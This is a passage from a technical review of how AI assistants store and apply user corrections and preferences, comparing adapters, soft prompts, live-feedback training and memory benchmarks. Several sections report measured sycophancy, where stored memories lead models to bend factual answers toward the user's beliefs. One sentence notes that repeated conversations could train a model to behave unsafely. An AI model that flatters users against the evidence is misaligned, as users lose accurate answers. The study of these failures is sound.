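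Plain DPO did worst on both measures, even though it used the same in-scope pairs as C3PO. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so the loss can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the unwanted one's probability falls faster. This may explain the poor adherence. If so, the SFT terms would help by keeping the model close to text it would normally write.

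These tests used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Larger current models are probably better at judging from a prompt whether an instruction applies, so C3PO's measured advantage is out of date, although these models still overgeneralize from text memories. The finding about training data is likely to hold for longer. Training only on the correction gives the model no evidence of when the correction doesn't apply. The training data needs to include such cases, just as a set of stored examples needs an email in which the user left the emoji alone.

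Users make more than one correction, so Stephan and colleagues also tested whether separately trained adapters work together. They trained adapters for 20 pieces of feedback, added them together in ten pairs, and found almost no loss of adherence and no additional out-of-scope change. This suggests that a system could train one adapter per correction and combine them without retraining. But the test combined only two adapters at a time, far fewer than the number of corrections a user might make in a year, and it did not focus on conflicting feedback.

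### How well adapters capture style

The strongest case for weights is writing style, because style shows in thousands of small choices that a user would struggle to list. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared adapters with retrieval on stories by 50 amateur authors. Each author's adapter was trained on up to 50 of their stories. The retrieval version put five passages from the same stories into the prompt of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Deng then hid the last 100 characters of five new stories per author and measured the probability each system assigned to the real ending.

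The adapters raised the log-probability of the author's actual words by an average of 0.473 nats (natural-log units) per token compared with a model that had no information about the author. Retrieval raised it by 0.060, and putting the author's whole history in the prompt raised it by 0.076. On average, the adapters made each token about 60% more probable, and retrieval made it about 6% more probable. The adapters did better for every author and on 240 of the 250 endings.

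It is less certain that readers would notice the difference. In comparisons where they picked a winner, two Claude models chose the adapter's continuations 60.3% and 67.5% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Premier chose them only 45.9% of the time. Deng judged 30 pairs blind and chose the adapter in 23 of the 29 that had a winner, but one of the Claude models split evenly on the same pairs.

The advantage also nearly disappeared on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the adapters' lead over retrieval fell from 0.413 nats per token to 0.003. Deng suspects that this model's heavier training to follow instructions limits how much an adapter can change its style. But the two models also differ in size and original training data, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. In the MIRROR experiments on headlines and abstracts, retrieved examples beat per-user adapters. Adapters' advantage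 in style therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

An adapter can fit someone's text without learning much that is particular to them. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for 150 real people on the web pages in their search histories. The adapters improved the very small base model's predictions of new pages from the same person's history by 0.380 nats per token. They also improved its predictions of other people's pages by about 0.273 nats per token, so more than two thirds of the gain was not specific to the individual.

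The researchers then gave the models general-knowledge questions that the participants had answered. After correcting for the models' bias toward certain phrases, they found that the adapters didn't make the models choose the participants' answers more often. When a participant had answered incorrectly, the adapter made the model less likely to choose that wrong answer. Knowledge questions don't measure preferences, but the result suggests that a model that predicts a person's text won't necessarily predict their choices.

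### Remembering what the user never said

Deng's other main test checked whether a system could tell what a user had said from what they hadn't. An artificial user's history might mention a move to Berlin but not a peanut allergy, and the system had to answer questions about both. Each of the 50 users had six questions of each kind. Deng instructed the retrieval system to say that the topic had not come up if it found nothing relevant, and tested the adapter both with a similar instruction and without one.

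| Memory | Correct about things the user had said | Correct about things the user had never said |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval with the instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 56.3% or 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter with a similar instruction | 42.0% or 70.7% | 53.3% |

Without the instruction, the adapter almost always invented a memory. Its training data contained only true facts about the user, so it had no examples of saying no. A retrieval system has more evidence, because a search that returns only irrelevant passages suggests that the topic never came up. The instruction closed about half the gap between the two on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval still led by 79 percentage points with the instruction in both prompts.

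Deng gives two sets of figures for how well the adapter remembers things the user had said, a higher set in the main results table and a lower set in an appendix. Deng says the appendix figures come directly from the result files. Two of them also appear elsewhere in the paper, 56.3% in the introduction and 42.0% as the starting point of a later experiment, so the lower set is more likely to be right. The instruction would be an easy remedy if it lowered the adapter's recall by only 3 points, as in the higher set, but in the lower set it lowers recall by 14 points.

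Retrieval's 99.0% also looks less impressive beside its 35.3%, which means it denied almost two thirds of what the user had said. Over both kinds of question, retrieval was right 67% of the time. The adapter with the instruction was right 48% of the time using the lower figures and 62% using the higher ones.

Deng found that the same group of weights was partly responsible for both true and false memories, so a developer could not remove it to prevent false memories without also harming true ones. Setting these weights to zero in each adapter made the model 33 points better at recognizing what the user had never said, but 20 points worse at recalling what the user had said.

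These were questions about facts, but a similar error with corrections would be awkward. A user who asks "Did I tell you not to use emojis with clients?" might be told that they did, and then wrongly assume the assistant is following an instruction they once gave.

### What happened on real data

On real product reviews, Deng's adapters correctly predicted the user's star rating, from one to five, 31.5% of the time. Always guessing five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time. About a fifth of the adapters' answers weren't a single digit. Some had the form "4/5", and others continued the review in the user's style.

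Deng reports that accuracy rose to 100% when the program allowed only the digits 1 to 5 as output, and concludes that the adapters had the right information but had stopped following instructions. The reported counts don't support that conclusion. Without this restriction, 63 of the 200 answers were correct and 159 were already a single digit, so correcting the format of the other 41 should have raised the total to at most 104 correct answers, or 52%. Perfect accuracy suggests an error in the evaluation, so the cause of the failure is still unknown.

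Other work suggests that the problem was how Deng's adapters were trained. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the same rating task with Llama-3.1-8B. A method with one adapter per user was wrong by 0.218 stars on average, which means it was exactly right at least 78% of the time. Retrieval was wrong by 0.375 stars at best. The model had first learned the rating task from many users' data, which by itself brought the average error down to 0.286 stars. Deng's adapters had to learn both the task and the person's preferences from 20 passes through a handful of reviews.

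A few corrections from one user are also very little data, so they probably work better for making small adjustments to a model that already writes good emails than for training one from scratch.

### Side effects and local edits

An adapter changes weights that the model uses for everything, so training it on one thing can make the model worse at others. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) measured this by training adapters on facts about 20 artificial users and testing the model on unrelated web text. Bits per byte, the average amount of information the model needs to predict each byte of text, rose from 0.730 by an average of 1.784, more than tripling.

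This was a harsh test because the model had only 1.2 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. Each fact also got 1,500 training steps without examples of behaviour to preserve, like those C3PO uses. When Li repeated the training on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the adapters improved average performance on questions that required reasoning about the facts, and at most 20% of users got a worse model. Li argues that the disturbance is still there but is harder to see in a stronger model.

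Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, also found only a small loss with a stronger model. Adapters trained on users' histories lowered Qwen3-8B's score on school mathematics from 92.3 to 90.7 and on general knowledge from 68.5 to 67.4. So for a user with a good model, a preference spreading to places where it doesn't belong is a bigger practical danger than the adapter breaking the model. Neither test would detect that kind of error, such as an emoji left out of a birthday message.

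Li's alternative confines each change to one place. It uses Engram, a type of model with a large lookup table beside the usual layers. As the model reads, it converts the last few tokens into addresses in the table and adds the values stored there to its internal state. To store "My cardiologist is Dr. Vasquez", the system finds the roughly 16 rows that the last words of "My cardiologist is" map to, and fills them with values that make the doctor's name the most probable continuation. The model reads those rows only when the same words appear again.

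The effect on unrelated text was 0.00005 bits per byte, about 1/33,000 of the effect of the ordinary adapters. The abstract mistakenly describes this ratio as a reduction in storage. The actual reduction for 100 facts is about 161-fold, from 14.2 megabytes per user to 88 kilobytes. Two users' rows usually have different addresses, so one table can hold both sets.

Engram is precise because it matches exact words, but this is also its main weakness. If the user phrases the question differently, the model reads other rows, so the system has to store the fact again for each expected phrasing. The model also can't combine facts by itself. When a question required linking two stored facts, such as who the user's doctor is and where that doctor works, it was right 12.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% when the question ended in the words of the second fact.

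To supply the missing reasoning, Li trained one adapter on other users' data and shared it among everyone. With both parts, the system answered 44% of indirect questions, compared with 6% for ordinary per-user adapters. Retrieval with the same shared adapter did slightly better, answering 54% with 34 facts to search and 47% with 1,000.

Li stored facts, and corrections would be harder to store this way. "No emojis in emails to my boss" has no fixed phrase that could serve as its address. The next request may mention "Dana", "my manager" or only an email address, and the emoji might come at any point in the reply. The table could store the fact that Dana is the boss, but the rule about emojis would have to be stored elsewhere. The method also requires a model trained with the lookup table from the start, so Li had to build four small models to test it.

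### Learned soft prompts

A soft prompt takes up a little space in the context window but doesn't change the model's weights. Before a model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a few such lists that training has adjusted directly and that don't correspond to any words. The system places them before the user's request, where they influence the model much as a written instruction would.

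Das and colleagues give each user a grid of about 65,000 trained numbers. A shared network uses the grid to build a different soft prompt for each question, whereas an ordinary soft prompt is the same for every request. They trained the grids on long conversation histories and tested them with multiple-choice questions about 20 users.

| Memory, with Qwen3-8B | All questions | Recalling facts | Following how preferences changed | Explaining why they changed |
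|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 53.3% | 46.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Learned grid | 48.2% | 35.6% | 66.9% | 80.8% |
| Retrieval | 44.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 64.9% |
| Adapter per user | 44.3% | 33.6% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 31.2% | 33.6% | 30.9% | 53.5% |

Like adapters, the learned grid was better at general patterns than at particular facts. On a different set of questions, most of which asked for details from conversations, it answered 33% correctly, compared with 51% for retrieval. It also scored only 3% at suggesting new ideas the user might like, compared with 20% for retrieval. Its main advantage was that it reduced the data the model had to hold in working memory from 3.6 gigabytes to 57 megabytes.

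Cao and colleagues combine a soft prompt for a user's lasting preferences with one that their system builds from past records for each request. To decide how much a record should count, they reduce its relevance score s according to its age:

adjusted score = s − λₜ log(1 + Δt) − λₒ log(1 + Δo)

Here Δt is the time since the record and Δo is the number of records since then. The system learns both λ values from the data, so how quickly old records lose their value can vary by task. The method scored at least as well as every alternative on all six tasks in the main comparison, which included rating products and writing headlines. It also needed 130 times fewer numbers per user than separate adapters.

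A single correction might have little effect in either system, because both learn what is typical of a long history, and "no emojis to my boss" is one line among thousands. Neither study tested whether the model would follow such a correction.

### Training on live corrections

C3PO generates training prompts from a one-sentence correction. Two methods from 2026 train directly on the conversation in which the user complains, without a separate step for writing examples.

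Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as hindsight. After the user replies, the system shows the model the original request again, together with the reply, and asks how probable each word of its first answer would now be. For the i-th token yᵢ, with x as the conversation so far and o as the user's reply, the training signal is

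Aᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o) / π(yᵢ | x)]

with both probabilities also taking account of the earlier words of the answer. If Aᵢ is negative, training makes the token less probable in similar situations, and if it is positive, more probable. Suppose the model gave the emoji a probability of 0.30 in its first draft, and only 0.03 once it has seen the complaint. The signal is then log 0.1, or about −2.3, while the words about the deadline keep a signal close to zero. This pinpoints the mistake although the user never marked it. If the user's next message is on a new subject, such as "What is 27*4?", the signal is close to zero throughout and the model hardly changes.

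The researchers tested the method on simulated users who preferred summaries in a certain style, such as concise, casual and beginner-friendly. A judge model rated the trained model's summaries better than the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Training worked at least as well as giving the original model a full description of the user. A larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

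These preferences applied to every response, so the test could not reveal overgeneralization. The method also has no step for deciding whether a complaint should affect later tasks. In one example, the user asks the assistant to rewrite an email in a formal tone, and the training signal penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The researchers describe this as teaching the model to be more formal in future work emails. But the user may have wanted a formal tone only for that email, and a system like TellOnce would have tried to determine this before storing anything.

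*OpenClaw-RL*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), adds a judge model that reads the user's reply to each response. The judge scores the whole response 1, 0 or −1 based on whether the user seems satisfied. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The system then compares the model's word probabilities with and without the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the full reply. Most replies can provide a score but few contain a useful correction, so the system trains on both scores and hints. It continues to answer users while it trains in the background.

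Wang and colleagues simulated a student who didn't want homework answers to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted warm feedback. The table gives the average number of sessions before the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

| Method | Student | Teaching assistant | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
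| Training one model shared by all three | 11.6 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| Training a separate model for each | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| Written notes (Mem0), separate for each | 13.4 | 16.0 | 15.8 |

With a separate model for each user, training took about as long as written notes on average (15.0 sessions against 15.1), and it was clearly slower for the student. Training was faster than written notes only when all three users shared one set of weights. The researchers suggest that the three users' aims are related. The aims were certainly compatible, since a model that became wordy, warm and plainly formatted in everything it wrote could have satisfied all three users. If two users wanted opposite things from the same task, a model with shared weights would have to favour one of them or find some other way to tell them apart.

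Ten or more sessions is also a long time to wait for a clear instruction to take effect. A system that stores "no emojis in emails to my boss" as text can apply it to the next email. Training on live conversations seems better suited to preferences that users express repeatedly and vaguely, such as wanting shorter or warmer answers.

### Inspecting, undoing and moving a trained preference

Asking the assistant what its adapter has learned is less reliable than reading a stored entry, because the assistant may invent memories, as it did in Deng's test. A developer can test the adapter with sample requests and look for unexpected changes, but will miss any that the tests don't cover. The training process is easier to inspect. The signal that Kleine Buening and colleagues use shows which words each complaint made less probable, so a system could keep that record and show the user what it had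 learned from a conversation.

How easily a user can undo a correction depends on how the system divided up its training. If each correction has its own adapter, the system can stop loading the adapter for the unwanted one. If one adapter contains all of a user's corrections, the system has to delete the unwanted correction from the training data and train a new adapter on the rest, so it must have kept the corrections in some other form. A single user's influence is even harder to remove from weights that several users share. Engram's rows are the easiest to undo, since restoring their old values removes the fact exactly.

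A system can also train the model in the opposite direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues switched a simulated user's preference from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. This helps when a user wants to replace one preference with another. But a user who says "Forget what I said about emojis" wants the assistant to return to its normal behaviour, and training it towards emojis could make it use more than it normally would. The reversal also relied on a stream of new complaints, which a real user would have to supply.

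Easy retraining also creates a risk. The researchers warn that their method can't distinguish a harmless preference from an attempt to use repeated conversations to train the model to behave unsafely. With written memory, a developer could at least search the entries for such attempts.

When the provider upgrades the base model, every design in this section requires training each user's memory again. An adapter adjusts particular grids of numbers in one model, and a new model has different grids. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so an adapter trained for one doesn't fit the other. Even if the sizes matched, the same adjustments could have a different effect. Soft prompts have the same limitation because they use one model's internal representation of text. Retraining on the same data may not produce the same result, as the loss of the style advantage on Llama shows.

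The provider can retrain an adapter only if it still has the original corrections, so the safest approach is to keep them as text and treat the adapter as replaceable. Deng's adapters took up to ten minutes each to train on one graphics processor. At ten minutes each, retraining a million users' adapters for a new model would take about 19 years on one processor, or a week on a thousand. A written rule needs no conversion, although the new model may interpret it differently.

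## Applying a stored preference where it does not belong

A model can misapply a correction even when the system has stored it word for word, because the model interprets it again each time it writes. Many chat assistants put their whole list of memories in the context window at the start of every conversation, so an entry about emojis is in the prompt whether the user wants a birthday message, a tax letter or advice about a rash.

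An assistant may apply a stored preference in the wrong setting, for example by putting the jokes a user enjoys in chat into a letter to a court clerk. It may bring in irrelevant personal facts, such as the user's schooldays in an answer about a rash. It may also bend a factual answer to fit what the user believes, which is called sycophancy. A correction such as a rule about emoji mostly risks being applied in the wrong setting, but it is usually stored with the user's personal facts and beliefs, and fixing one of these mistakes may do little to prevent the others.

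### Letters to strangers

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoid applying stored preferences where they don't belong when writing to a third party. Each of 10 invented users had a memory of about 152 entries. Five were preferences about the assistant's role, style and tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname for the user. The rest were facts. Each user had 39 writing tasks, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent or applying to a bank for a loan.

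Three annotators judged whether each preference suited each task, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Bold formatting suits the tax letter, for instance, but a humorous tone does not. Let g be 1 if a preference suits the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let z be 1 if a judge model finds the preference in the finished letter. The two scores are

misapplication rate = (cases with g = 0 and z = 1) / (cases with g = 0)

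appropriate application rate = (cases with g = 1 and z = 1) / (cases with g = 1)

A model that ignored its memory would score 0% on both misapplication and appropriate application, and one that applied every stored preference everywhere would score 100% on both. A model that can tell when a preference applies would score low on the first and high on the second.

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application |
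|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

All ten models could list every preference when the researchers asked, so retrieval was not the problem. One letter to a tenant screening company compared the user's rental history to "a salad bar at a donut convention", and one to an insurance agent included the line "It's Rambo here!" Emojis and nicknames were especially hard for models to leave out.

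Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more strongly also overapply them more. The table supports this only weakly. The correlation between the application and misapplication rates is about 0.49, but it falls to about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, which is much smaller than the other models. Five models applied between 87% and 89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%.

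Better evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised both rates in the two model families compared. The reasoning versions also followed instructions better in general, so they may have treated each stored preference as another instruction to carry out.

The researchers then told the models to include preferences that suited the task and leave out the rest. Misapplication fell from 86.5% to 12.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, from 53.0% to 14.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 41.0% to 21.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 61.2% to 40.7% with DeepSeek V3.2. Appropriate application fell by less than four percentage points in each case. With this instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the plain version on both measures.

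These models could therefore often recognize an unsuitable preference when prompted to consider whether it fit. Prompting solved most of the problem for two of the four models, although Yoon and colleagues are right that it doesn't solve it completely. Real correspondence is harder because it includes cases on which people disagree, and the researchers had removed those. An email to the whole team with the boss copied in might well have been one of them.

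### Facts the request doesn't call for

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a request and about ten memories. In 200 cases, memories from one part of the user's life could leak into an answer about another. Another 200 tested sycophancy, and in the remaining 100 the model needed a memory to answer well. The table shows failure rates for some of the models.

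| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o rarely applied memories where they did not belong, partly because it made little use of memory at all. Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories almost every time and still misapplied fairly few.

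These rates don't measure how often leakage happens in everyday use. The researchers used a search program that generated many variations of each case and favoured those that made a set of test models fail. People then checked the results for realism. For leakage and sycophancy, a case also counted as failed if any one of three answers failed. With a leakage score of 53%, the failure rate for a single answer could range from 22%, if failures are spread evenly across cases, to 53%, if they are concentrated in certain cases.

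When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the failures depend on which memory is paired with which request. In some failing pairs, the memory and the request shared a broad theme, and in others they shared a phrase. In a third kind, the model applied something true of the user to another person in the request.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of storing memories. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories, and tested each model without memory, with plain retrieval and with three systems that process conversations into memories (Mem0, MEMOS and MemU). Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references on questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. It scored 77.6 with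 plain retrieval, 48.2 with Mem0, 42.7 with MEMOS and 38.0 with MemU.

The overall scores are harder to interpret because a third of each score measures repetition, based on the similarity between a model's answers to related questions. An assistant would therefore lose marks for correctly giving a user short bullet points every time.

A memory system can bring in more irrelevant facts without remembering more. Mem0 brought in more of them than plain retrieval did, but answered only 6.1% of questions about past conversations, compared with 48.7% for plain retrieval. Better recall might still explain the intrusive memories in MEMOS, which answered 77.9%.

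The researchers propose two causes. The memory systems almost always returned something, even when nothing stored was relevant. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the request. Attention is the weight a model places on earlier text as it writes. It is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, so the evidence for the first cause is stronger.

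A stricter search removes irrelevant memories, but it also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues loaded a memory only if its similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 lowered leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. It also raised the failure rate on cases that needed a memory from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had in effect stopped using its memory. Having a second model choose the memories lowered leakage to 31% and raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%, but it hardly changed sycophancy.

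### Answers that bend towards the user

Sycophancy is hard to filter out because even a true and relevant memory can cause it. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a model only accurate and relevant memories, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% without memories to 77.3% with them. Of the answers that had been right, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these followed the memory. *MemAdapter* gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. That fact justifies explaining a new guideline in technical language, but not recommending the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favour another.

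How a system stores a conversation can make this worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. They then asked the model a related question, giving it the conversation in different forms. The table shows how often the model gave the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any history.

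| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Short notes extracted by Mem0 | 4.3% | 41.0% |
| The same notes, with a warning that they may be wrong | 2.4% | 26.5% |
| Mem0 notes that also covered the assistant's side | 2.2% | 20.3% |
| A prose summary of both sides | 1.3% | 12.8% |

Mem0 extracted notes mainly from what the user said, so it recorded the belief and lost the assistant's objections to it. The summaries were about as short as the notes, so length does not explain the summaries' better results. The rate with Mem0 on moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had conceded the point during the conversation.

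This gives summaries an advantage over extracted notes, at least when a model summarizes a single conversation. Bensal and colleagues expect their summaries to get worse as histories grow, because their system cannot reconcile a new summary with an old one. They tested beliefs, not corrections, but a correction can lose its context in the same way. If the user says "no emojis" and then agrees that one is fine in a birthday message, a note drawn only from the correction will omit the exception.

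### Grouping memories and limiting their influence

One simple remedy is to group the assistant's memories by topic. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, so the assistant no longer received one long list. They tested seven models on PersistBench without changing the memories themselves.

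The best version, which could add new headings when needed, reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average, from 56.2% to about 47%. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%. A fixed set of headings reduced leakage by 5.7 points, and adding subheadings reduced it by only 4.2. None of the versions reduced sycophancy much, which went from 96.5% to about 95%.

Ning and colleagues later tested the best version with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and five memory systems that retrieved memories before grouping them. Leakage rose by 1 to 2.5 points in all five. It started at only 30% to 39%, so retrieval may already have removed the clutter that grouping helps with. The benefit seems to depend on the model and on how the system loads its memories.

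Ning and colleagues' method, MemAdapter, targets sycophancy using a series of prompts, without training. For each retrieved memory, the model generates hypothetical tasks in which the memory might come up and writes down what the memory could and could not justify in each. It then reads the actual request and turns these limits into an instruction, such as "use the user's profession to choose the level of detail, but not to choose the treatment". Finally, it writes the answer and checks that each main claim has a proper source.

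On PersistBench, MemAdapter lowered the sycophancy failure rate by 21 to 31 points, to between 51% and 58.5%. Extra computation explains only part of the gain. On another benchmark, three rounds of ordinary reflection reached an average accuracy of about 84% with one memory system, compared with 90% for MemAdapter. The method can also make a model worse at using personal memories when it should. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened with three of the five memory systems, although average accuracy rose with all five.

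MemAdapter changed leakage much less, with results from a fall of 10.5 points to a rise of 0.5. A simpler method, in which the model discards unnecessary memories, cut leakage by at least 10 points in four of the five systems but lowered sycophancy by at most 5 points. An assistant might therefore need to decide whether to use a memory before deciding how much influence to give it.

### Working out whether the user wants the memory used

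A search for stored preferences that resemble a request can find ones that shouldn't be applied to it. Suppose a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to. The search would find the music preference, but the user almost certainly doesn't want it applied. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark built from requests like this. For each stored preference, the model has to decide whether to ignore it, offer suggestions based on it alongside general ones, or build the whole answer around it.

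When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models chose correctly only 6% to 38% of the time, although the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. The results show no clear trend with model capability, although the researchers suggest that more capable models do worse. GPT-5 scored 12% and GPT-4.1 scored 28%, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest, at 6%.

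Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, uses Bayes' rule. If q is the request, m the memory and i what the user might want, then

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Suppose an assistant has stored the overbroad summary "User dislikes emojis", and the user asks for "something silly for Sam's birthday". Based on the summary alone, the assistant might put the chance that the user wants no emojis at 70%. But the wording of the request is also evidence. If a user who wanted no emojis had a 10% chance of phrasing the request this way, and a user who didn't mind them had a 40% chance (these numbers are invented), then the chance that emojis are welcome is (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 63%.

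RP-Reasoner approximates this with rankings. For each possible intention, the model generates the request as the user would have worded it, then ranks the intentions by how close that wording is to the real request. It separately ranks them by how plausible they are given the memory, and chooses the intention with the lowest total rank. Using ranks discards how strong the evidence is. If both rankings have the same top two intentions but in opposite order, their totals are equal and the system picks one at random.

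On RPEval's cases with several preferences, the method raised the share of correct decisions from 40.0% to 52.2%, and the share of cases with every decision correct from 1.3% to 24.0%. The researchers also report that it resolved about 80% of known failures from a large commercial assistant. It made 83.4% of the individual decisions in those failures correctly, but a plain prompt already got 54.8% right.

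### What people prefer

In these benchmarks, researchers or judge models decide when memory is appropriate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which users made that judgment about their own memories. Eighty-seven participants each built a profile from their ChatGPT history and recent events in their lives. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had actually asked, one written with nine retrieved memories and one without. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use memory.

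| Prompt | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The model mattered more than the prompt. With the middle prompt, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory substantially changed the answer, so the results are weak evidence about requests where it would have little effect. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

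Participants tended to prefer the answer with memory when the memories were relevant to the question and justified the model's assumptions. They disliked answers that assumed more about them than the question established. Length and headings affected their preferences even more, so some of the preference for personalized answers may be a preference for longer ones.

Automatic judges favored answers with memory more often than people did. On the pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a judge model and 81.1% for a standard reward model that was given the memories. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well with such judges would probably make it use memory more than people want.

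### Storing the scope with the preference

The preferences in BenchPreS have no stated scope. For example, "She prefers a sarcastic or ironic tone" could apply only to chats with the assistant or to everything it writes. The high misapplication rates therefore show how models guess at a missing scope, and they don't measure how well a model would follow a stated one.

Scoped rules and verbatim sentences state where a preference applies, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Examples make the inference easier, but rewritten summaries often omit the condition. *EvoMemState* (2026), a memory system for personal agents, labels each entry as global or as limited to a domain, a task or a situation. It also stores preferences separately from facts about the world, on the principle that "Evidence does not become less true because the user prefers otherwise". This separation could help with sycophancy,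 because it lets the model distinguish the user's opinions from facts.

A system could also add limits to entries that lack them. The first step of MemAdapter doesn't depend on the user's request, so a system could run it once when saving a memory and store the results. In one of Ning and colleagues' tests, this step alone raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 84.3%. The limits would still be the model's guesses, so the user should be able to see and correct them.

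Few experiments have changed the format of a memory while keeping its content the same. Hannoon and colleagues did so by adding headings. Bensal and colleagues gave models the same full conversation, either with a minimal prompt or with one that presented it as stored memories. The memory prompt raised the rate of sycophantic answers on moral dilemmas from 12.6% to 21.4%, so the way a system introduces an entry can affect answers even when the entry's wording stays the same. Bensal and colleagues also compared notes with summaries, and Hu and colleagues compared memory systems, but in both comparisons each format could keep different information from the same conversations.

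None of these studies compared the same preference stored as a verbatim sentence, a scoped rule, a summary and an example, both where it applied and where it didn't. For corrections, the C3PO experiment comes closest, since it made that comparison between feedback in a prompt and the same feedback in trained weights. The letters in BenchPreS would suit a test of the other formats. One group of models could receive "prefers jokes" and another "prefers jokes when chatting with the assistant", and the difference in how often they misapplied the preference would show how much the added condition matters.

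## Preferences that change and memories that conflict

Storing a correction's scope prevents some conflicts between corrections, but others appear only over time. Suppose the user says in March, "No emojis in emails to my boss." In September the assistant drafts a message to Dana, the boss, and the user replies, "Add an emoji. This sounds cold." The two corrections seem to contradict each other, and the system has to decide what to keep.

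### Four kinds of conflict

The right update depends on what lies behind the September message.

| Kind of conflict | What happened | Right update | Emoji in the next routine email to Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | The user and Dana now joke with each other | Replace the March rule | Yes |
| Exception | Dana had just won an award | Keep the March rule and add an exception for congratulations | No |
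| Different scopes | The draft was a chat message, and the March rule covers emails | Keep both, each with its own scope | No |
| Mistaken entry | A colleague wrote the comment, and the user pasted it in with the draft | Delete the September entry | No |

A system that always replaces an older correction with a newer one handles changes of mind correctly, but it mistakes one-time exceptions for new preferences. If the system instead treats every contradiction as an exception, a user who has changed their mind and now wants emoji must ask for them again in every email.

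The mistaken entry can also be the older one. If the system summarized the March sentence as "User dislikes emojis", it should delete that summary and go back to the original sentence.

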